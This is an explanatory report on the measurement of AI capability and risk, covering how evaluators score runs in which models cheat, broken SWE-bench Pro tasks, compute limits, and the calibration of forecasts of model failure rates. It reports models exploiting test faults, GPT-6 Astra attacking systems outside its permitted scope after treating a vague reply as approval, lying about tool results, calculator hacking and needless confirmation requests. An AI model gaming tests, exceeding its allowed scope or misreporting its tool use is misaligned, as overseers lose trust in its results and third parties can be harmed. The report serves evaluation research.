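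In some runs, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. METR calls this cheating, and it detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
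| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval for the standard rule excludes both other estimates because it accounts for random variation but not for the choice of rule. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Counting cheating runs as failures makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly, and counting them as successes makes it too high if the model could not have solved them all. The two estimates are lower and upper limits if METR detected all the cheating, but undetected cheating would make even the lower limit too high. The upper limit here, 270 hours, is of little use because it is far beyond what these tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks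 that were most informative about the horizon.

The choice of rule can change how models rank. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

Other evaluators also have to choose how to score runs in which a model cheats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it. The news site The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1%, or 67 of 475 runs, for GPT-5.4. Scoring those 67 runs as successes rather than failures can change a simple pass rate by at most 14.1 percentage points. A time horizon can change much more, because it depends heavily on a few long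 tasks and may extrapolate beyond them.

Although runs in which a model cheats are poor evidence of its capability, they are useful evidence of its propensity to cheat, so evaluators should report how often these runs occur and also decide how to score them. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

Safety tests also require a choice about what to count. Suppose the company's assistant tried to take a harmful action in 6 more sessions, but a permission check stopped it. The rate is 20 per 100,000 sessions if the company counts only completed actions and 50 if it also counts blocked attempts. The first rate suits a forecast for a product with the same check, and the second is more informative about the model itself. If the company chooses the rule before seeing the results, it can't pick the one that gives the more convenient rate.

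### Faulty test items

Even when everyone agrees on the scoring rule, a test may fail correct work or pass incorrect work. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. A model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

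OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of a set of 731 coding tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final judgement, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this process identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults the filter missed there would raise the total.

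A faulty task can lower or raise the score, depending on the fault. Some hidden tests require details that are missing from the instructions, and some instructions leave out requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. These faults cause competent models to fail, which lowers the score. Other hidden tests check too little, so incomplete work passes and the score rises. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

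A model can pass a task that is counted as broken. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 must have been.

The same arithmetic limits the possible pass rate on sound tasks. With 249 broken tasks, the model could have passed all of them and only 338 of the 482 sound ones, or it could have passed every sound task. Its pass rate on sound tasks is therefore between 70% and 100%. With 200 broken tasks, the range is 73% to 100%. Anyone with the individual results can score the sound tasks separately to get a single figure, and should publish it next to the original score.

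Collecting more tasks by the same method would probably reproduce the same faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the older SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its material in training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after the audit. Access to answers also inflates scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

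Which test error is more dangerous for a release decision depends on what the test measures. If a broken test lowers a model's score on a dangerous capability, the model could appear to be below a safety threshold that it has actually crossed. The same fault in a test of useful skills would mostly make the model look less capable than it is.

### Test conditions

A sound test with sensible scoring measures a model only under the test's conditions, which include the time and computing budget, the tools, the instructions and the safeguards. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is.

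Limited compute budgets are a common cause of errors that more tests don't remove. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the compute limit changes the measured capability of AI agents and how fast capability seems to advance. The Decoder reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained the most. A fixed budget can therefore hide part of the difference between an old model and a new one. METR (2026) suggests that a single score is adequate when extra spending barely changes it. When spending makes a large difference, the metric should account for it. Evaluators can do this by running the same tasks at several budgets and reporting the score at each. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

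Software faults can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI reads transcripts of its tests to find bugs that stopped an agent from completing a task, since a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a bug or a lack of skill caused a failure.

Removing safeguards creates a different problem. AISI switches off developers' cybersecurity filters in some of its tests to measure what the underlying model can do. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, against targets outside the permitted scope of simulated security exercises. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

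OpenAI's released service combines trained refusals with safety classifiers and later detection of abuse, as OpenAI describes, so the 29.2% needs adjusting before anyone uses it to forecast the public product's behaviour. For similar tasks, a rough adjustment is:

rate with safeguards = rate without safeguards × share of attacks that the safeguards miss

If the safeguards missed 5% of these attacks (an invented figure), the rate would fall to about 1.5% of runs. The evaluator would need to measure the safeguards' miss rate on attacks that the model starts on its own, because safeguards that catch harmful requests from users may work less well against them. Even then, the 1.5% would apply only to similar security exercises, which are a tiny part of ordinary use.

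The instructions also affected the result. When AISI stated more clearly which systems were in scope, the model still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. It often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, whereas a real supervisor might have refused. AISI's main stated limitation is that the model may have known it was in a simulation. This could have made the model more careful, because it suspected a test, or less careful, because it thought nobody could be hurt.

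The two newer models ranked in the opposite order when OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because everyday programming offers fewer occasions for an attack than a security exercise does. Which of the two models is safer therefore depends on what they are used for.

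A single test can overstate risk in some ways and understate it in others. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes out of 12 put the true success rate under those conditions above 78%, with 95% confidence. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards were off, no human defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result could also understate what the model can do with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

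Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes the results as minimum capabilities. That is reasonable for the network as it was, but because of the unintended access, the result may overstate how well the model would do from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. Changing one condition at a time like this lets evaluators measure its effect.

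When a test has several biases, evaluators can multiply their plausible effects to get a range. Suppose the company thinks that awareness hid up to half of its assistant's failures, so the measured rate should be multiplied by 1 to 2. Suppose it also tested without an output filter that customers will have, and that the filter stops 50% to 90% of failures, which multiplies the rate by 0.1 to 0.5. A measured rate of 20 per 100,000 then becomes 2 to 20 per 100,000, before any allowance for random error. The range is tenfold even though the two biases have opposite effects. Its ends depend on the company's judgement about awareness and the filter, so it isn't a 95% interval, and more of the same tests won't narrow it.

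## How can a risk forecast be checked and recalibrated?

A company that has to guess how far its tests understate or overstate risk can learn from its earlier guesses if it wrote them down before release and compared them with what happened. One comparison proves little, but a long series can show whether the forecasts tend to be too low, too high or too confident, and the company can then correct the next one.

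### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between forecasts and what later happens. It applies to intervals as well as to probabilities and rates, so calibrated 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, by Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, gives the general version for forecasts that are whole distributions. Under "average calibration", outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 50th percentile half the time, and so on for every percentile.

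Calibration alone isn't hard to achieve. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "climatological forecast", which assigns the long-run average to every case. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which cases need attention. Deciding that requires discrimination, the ability to tell high risks from low ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling every probability wouldn't change it.

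Suppose the company releases 100 updates to its assistant and 10 of them cause an incident. Ana gives every update a 10% chance of causing one. Ben labels 20 updates risky and gives each a 40% chance, and gives each of the other 80 a 2.5% chance. Carla labels the same 20 risky but gives each a 90% chance, and gives each of the rest a 1% chance. Of the 20 updates labeled risky, 8 cause an incident, and so do 2 of the other 80.

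| Forecaster | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.83 | 0.068 | 0.228 |
| Carla | No | 0.83 | 0.118 | 0.385 |

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened). Lower is better for both. Ana's forecasts are calibrated but uninformative, yet she scores better than Carla. Carla has good judgement about which updates are risky, but her overconfidence worsens her score more than that judgement improves it.

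Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes the probability is 10% and reports q, her expected Brier score is 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q², which is lowest at q = 0.1.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events very differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain the difference through the decisions a forecast might inform. If missing a dangerous fault does 99 times as much harm as a needless delay, a company should delay whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. A different ratio of harms gives a different cutoff. The Brier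 score averages the harm from wrong decisions over all cutoffs from 0 to 100%, weighting them equally. The logarithmic score weights a cutoff c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a 1% cutoff counts about 25 times as much as a 50% one.

The logarithmic score therefore suits severe, unlikely harms better, but a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the average score infinite. The *Consequentialist Critique* offers versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range of cutoffs, such as 0.1% to 5%. Few researchers use proper scores. In the paper's review of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, fewer than 15% reported a Brier score and fewer than 5% reported a logarithmic score.

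### Scoring a forecast rate

Forecasts of rates, such as those Williams and colleagues made for ChatGPT, need their own scores. Multiplicative error is the forecast divided by the observed rate, or the observed rate divided by the forecast, whichever is larger. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 has an error of 2 if the observed rate is 10 or 40 per 100,000. This measure treats common and rare failures alike, whereas a plain difference of 20 per 100,000 is trivial for a common behaviour and enormous for a rare one. But multiplicative error is undefined when nobody observes any failures, and it ignores how much data there is.

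The binomial negative log-likelihood takes the amount of data into account. If the forecast rate is r and the company later finds k failures in n sessions, the score is

−ln[ C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^(n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions from n. This is the logarithmic score applied to the count, so lower is again better. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000 and the company finds 2 failures in 5,000 sessions, or 40 per 100,000. The score is only about 0.4 worse than that of a forecast of exactly 40, because 2 failures where 1 was expected is ordinary luck. If it finds 400 failures in a million sessions, the multiplicative error is still 2, but the score is about 77 worse, and luck can't explain the difference. A company should publish both numbers, since one gives the size of the miss and the other the strength of the evidence for it.

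### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows which forecasts are too high or too low. The evaluator groups similar forecasts, then plots each group's average forecast on the horizontal axis against the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Carla's forecasts would give two points, one at 90% forecast and 40% observed, and the other at 1% forecast and 2.5% observed. A line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

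Each point on the diagram needs a confidence interval. For 8 incidents in 20 updates, the exact 95% interval is 19% to 64%, so Carla's forecast of 90% was clearly too high. For 2 in 80, it is 0.3% to 8.7%, which includes her forecast of 1%, so we can't yet conclude that her low forecasts were wrong. For rare failures, both axes should be logarithmic, because on linear axes forecasts of 1% and 0.01% are too close together for a hundredfold error to be visible.

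### Recalibration

If forecasts have been wrong in a consistent way, a rule fitted to the past can correct new ones. Platt scaling works on log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits two numbers:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

Here p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. A value of b below 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and changing a shifts them all up or down. Fitting the rule to Carla's record gives a = −1.46 and b = 0.48, which turns her 90% into 40% and her 1% into 2.5%. If she gave an update 50%, the company would use 19%. Her corrected forecasts are identical to Ben's, because her ordering was already as good as his. Ana's forecasts can't improve in this way, because she always gave the same number and the rule would only change it to another.

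For small probabilities, the formula is close to p′ = e^a × p^b. With little data, the company can fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which amounts to multiplying every forecast by the same factor. If its forecasts added up to 20 incidents and 30 happened, the factor is about 1.5.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the forecast rises. Suppose the company has four groups of 100 forecasts, at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and the events that follow number 0, 3, 1 and 12. The third group has fewer events than the second despite its higher forecast, so the method merges the two and uses their combined rate. The corrected probabilities are 0%, 2%, 2% and 12%. This method can fix distortions that a two-number correction can't fix, but it also follows noise more closely. The corrected 0% comes from 100 forecasts without an event, which by the rule of three is compatible with a risk as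 high as 3%.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the two methods on machine-learning classifiers in 2005. Platt scaling did better on small calibration sets, and isotonic regression matched or overtook it at around 1,000 cases. When failures are rare, the number of recorded failures matters more than the total number of cases. A company with ten recorded incidents has barely enough data for Platt scaling, and should test the fitted rule on later forecasts that were not used to fit it.

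Another correction applies when evaluators have deliberately filled a test set with failures. Suppose an automated monitor was trained on sessions, half of which were harmful, and it gives a new session a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. In real use, 20 sessions in 100,000 are harmful, or odds of about 1 to 5,000. Multiplying the two odds gives 9 to 5,000, or a chance of about 0.2%. Flores and colleagues set out this adjustment in a clinical paper, along with its assumption that harmful cases look the same in the evaluators' data and in real use and differ only in frequency. Failures that evaluators wrote themselves may not meet this assumption.

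### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other shape. Suppose the company has forecast failure rates for 19 earlier releases, and its largest error was a factor of 3 in either direction. If the next release is like the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The company can therefore divide and multiply its new forecast by 3 to get an interval with at least 95% confidence. A forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 becomes an interval of about 7 to 60 per 100,000.

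For n past errors and a confidence level of 1 − α, the method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only 9 past releases, the largest error supports at most 90% confidence, so a 95% interval would have to be infinitely wide.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past and new errors is equally probable. A new model may break that assumption by recognising tests that its predecessors missed or by having tools that they lacked. The assumption also fails if errors have been growing from one release to the next, because the newest error is then more likely than the others to be the largest. If all 19 past errors come from different kinds of misbehaviour in a single model, they are reasonable evidence about a twentieth kind in that model, but they do not show how much errors vary between models.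 No formula corrects for these problems, so the company has to argue that the new model is similar enough to earlier ones, or widen the interval by judgement.

### Calibration where the decision falls

Forecasts that are well calibrated on average can still mislead the people who act on them. Suppose the company gives each of 100 updates an upper limit on monthly failures, with a stated 90% chance of staying below it. Ten updates exceed their limits, which matches the stated chance. But the company had released the 50 updates with the lowest forecasts without extra protections, and 8 of the 10 misses were among those 50, where it expected 5. If each miss costs €100,000, the company budgeted €500,000 for the unprotected releases and lost €800,000.

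This pattern is common because choosing the lowest forecasts selects both for risks that are low and for risks that the forecaster underestimated.

Sahoo and colleagues propose a stricter standard, threshold calibration, for decisions that depend on whether a forecast falls above or below a cutoff. For every possible cutoff, the percentiles must hold separately among the cases forecast above it and among those forecast below it. Their example is a hospital that books a new patient if it expects a current one to leave within a few days. They call the difference between the loss a forecast implies and the loss that results the "reliability gap". They prove that this gap is zero for all such decisions, however much loss each type of error causes, if and only if the forecast is threshold calibrated.

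Their method for achieving it finds the cutoff at which calibration is worst, splits the cases there, applies isotonic regression to each part, and repeats until the worst error is small enough. On hospital stays and several standard datasets, it reduced the gap more than the alternatives without making the decisions worse. The guarantee covers average losses, not single decisions, so it is less useful to a company facing one very large release. The method also needs plenty of data. In the invented example, luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 9% of the time. A company with a short record can at least check the forecasts that led it to release separately from those that didn't.

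### Rare and prevented outcomes

If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, two or more of them happen about 26% of the time. Seeing exactly two is only about 1.5 times as probable if the true chance is 2% each, so it is weak evidence against the forecasts. Four or more would suggest that the forecasts were too low, since correct forecasts would produce that many less than 2% of the time. A developer would need about 900 forecasts of 1% to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that they should have been 2%. No developer has released 900 major models, so nobody can check forecasts of rare disasters directly by counting disasters.

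The arithmetic also assumes independence. If all 100 events depend on one shared fault, 100 incidents would count as one surprise instead of 100.

Forecasts are also hard to check when the company acts on them. Suppose it forecasts, for each of ten updates, a 30% chance that the assistant will delete customer files in the first month. The company then adds a confirmation step to all ten, and no files are deleted. If the forecasts had been right and the company had done nothing, the chance of seeing no deletions would have been only about 3%, so the forecaster looks far too pessimistic. A forecaster who raised false alarms would have the same record. Recalibrating on these outcomes would lower future forecasts, and the company might then skip the precaution that was working.

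Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem. The company makes one forecast for release with the confirmation step and another for release without it, then scores only the one whose condition came true. The other stays untested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains the same limit in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and organisers have to refund the bets when the condition fails.

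A conditional forecast can also be correct but misleading about cause and effect. The essay's example is the chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win an election. That chance may be high because a bad economy makes them more likely to win, so we can't infer from it what their victory would cause. Similarly, releases without a confirmation step may have few incidents because the company omits the step only when it already believes the update is harmless. To find out what the step does, someone has to vary it and keep everything else the same. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, is trying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. A company can do something similar by running its assistant on copies of files with the step switched off, though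 the results are direct evidence only about the test environment, not about customers.

### Predicting test results instead of incidents

In a proposal published by the research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests that developers predict held-out test results. This avoids both problems, because the outcomes can be common and are available whether or not anyone adds a safeguard to the product. In his version for regulators, the regulator builds new tests of the same general kind as the developer's but with more varied inputs. The developer gets a detailed description of the tests and makes its predictions in a monitored room. If the predictions are poor, the regulator might require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

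If the model fails 95% of the tests, a developer can score 95% on yes-or-no questions by always predicting failure, so the 50% accuracy that Chan treats as chance is too low a baseline. Asking for probabilities and using a proper score would fix that, provided that the regulator compares the developer with a forecaster who knows only the average failure rate. Chan suggests a comparison group that has only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

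He also considers penalising developers more for underestimating a dangerous capability than for overestimating it, because underestimates do more harm, but he notes that developers would then learn to overestimate. Possible remedies are to grade the reasoning as well as the number, or to penalise consistent overestimation. It would be simpler to score the probabilities neutrally and account for the greater harm from underestimates when deciding on release.

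A more basic limit is that the proposal only measures how well a developer can use results from one set of tests to predict results on another. If the model can distinguish both sets of tests from real use, the developer could predict the test results perfectly and still be wrong about how the model behaves with customers. Chan also acknowledges that nearly everyone may predict badly, in which case the exercise would provide little information about any particular developer.

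### How past forecasts of AI turned out

The largest public forecasting records cover how fast AI performance would improve rather than how often released systems would cause harm. They are still useful because a developer that expects a capability in three years may not prepare safeguards in case it arrives this year.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of their 172 questions had an answer. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

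| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same progress in language models lay behind all four of these events, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. If they were certain to happen together or not at all, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, which would still be a bad error, but only one. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see the whole period since 2022 this way, as one large correlated error that need not continue. Others think starting from historical averages works badly in AI.

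Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, although the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. A single correction fitted to all the questions would therefore combine forecasts that were too low with others that were too high, and might leave the AI forecasts almost as wrong as before. The Institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so a good short-term record is weak support for anyone's estimate of extreme risk.

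The Institute's newer panel made a similar error, which became apparent much sooner. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was plainly too low, but the score is imprecise. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means 5 solved. The exact 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate is 12% to 62%.

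Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the forecasts he made as a member of that panel. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Three of his formal forecasts had intervals that contained the outcome, and the two that missed were too low. He attributes part of the error to how he treated a speed-up in progress in 2024. He set his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued.

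Some forecasts of AI progress were about right, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark and the most worrying one for a safety team to get wrong. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, put actual progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Recalibrating by multiplying every AI forecast upwards would have made the *AI 2027* forecast less accurate.

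These records also show why a good score over one period is poor evidence of skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. Most of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner has an even chance of an excellent score, and is more likely to rank first than a calibrated rival who spreads the probability. Forecasters who predicted fast progress in AI benefited in the same way, whether or not they had good reasons.

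AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on general questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results consistent with equal accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Both contests use questions whose answers were still unknown when the forecasts were made. Tests on past events are less trustworthy because the answer can leak. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025, as if it were still 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question was already settled in 2025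 can infer that the answer is "no".

A company could ask an AI forecasting system for forecasts on hundreds of updates at little cost, but a release decision needs conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI systems have also made the same error as human forecasters about progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, the leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to formally validate the solution.

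## Can failure rates in ordinary use be predicted before release?

A developer can check a forecast of its chatbot's failure rate within weeks of release, whereas forecasts of AI progress can take years to check. In 2026, OpenAI checked forecasts from deployment simulation, a method that runs a candidate model on contexts from earlier real use. The forecasts were accurate for some large changes in behaviour but far off for others. On average, they were no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the last one.

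### The procedure

Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates by having the candidate model write the next reply in conversations from the previous model. The forecast is the share of these replies that a grader flags. They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Before grading, they search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. They then fix the grader's instructions for each kind and freeze the resulting rates, so they can repeat the same measurement on real conversations after release.

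The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about what a tool returned or asking needless questions instead of doing the task.

Some forecasts are based on very few flagged replies. The researchers estimated rates as (k + ½)/(n + 1) for k flagged replies in n, to avoid predicting a rate of exactly zero. With no flags in 200,000 replies, this gives 0.25 per 100,000.

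The search for new kinds of misbehaviour matters because nobody can forecast the rate of a behaviour they haven't thought of. The search would have found calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search) in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The researchers assume that the search finds any behaviour that appears at least 10 times. The only evidence for this is that it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

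### The preregistered tests

The researchers preregistered their forecasts by filing them, along with the planned tests, in a public archive before looking at the results. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

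The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes each failure rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. For each category, they fitted a line relating earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their failure rates in real use, both on logarithmic scales. They then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast. They could do this for only nine categories, and they fitted each line to only three earlier models.

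After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had made the challenging-prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the last model's rates look like a worse guide than they were. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation had the better logarithmic score, with the p-value for its average score:

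| Version of the forecasts | Against the last model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed after the update | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

To get the p-value, the researchers took the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category and tried every possible combination of plus and minus signs on those differences. If neither forecast were better, every combination would be equally likely. A p-value of 0.66 means that about two thirds of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did. The results therefore don't support the claim that the simulation predicts better than the previous model's rates, but with only 20 categories, they don't show that the two are equally good either.

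The final result against challenging prompts is just below the usual 5% significance threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The first row contains the only forecasts made before release, and these did not significantly beat either alternative.

### Direction and size

The simulation was much better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three successive releases, the nine categories with challenging prompts give 27 changes. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and challenging prompts did so in 7.

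That gap is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts were in extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and challenging prompts on 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from analyses of releases whose outcomes were already known. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and challenging prompts 9 times, about as well as guessing.

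The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the two success rates, 92% and 54%, but not that the simulation failed its test against the previous model's rates. Readers could easily conclude that the simulation had beaten every alternative.

A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change a lot. Choosing them afterwards favours the simulation, because the previous model's rate is then wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 by definition. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only 3 of the other 9.

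Before release, a decision-maker sees only the forecast changes. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates then moved in the forecast direction and three moved the other way. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
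|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools (first row) was within 5% of the new rate, even though the rate had more than tripled. Calculator hacking (last row) also more than tripled, but the simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A team that relied on that forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

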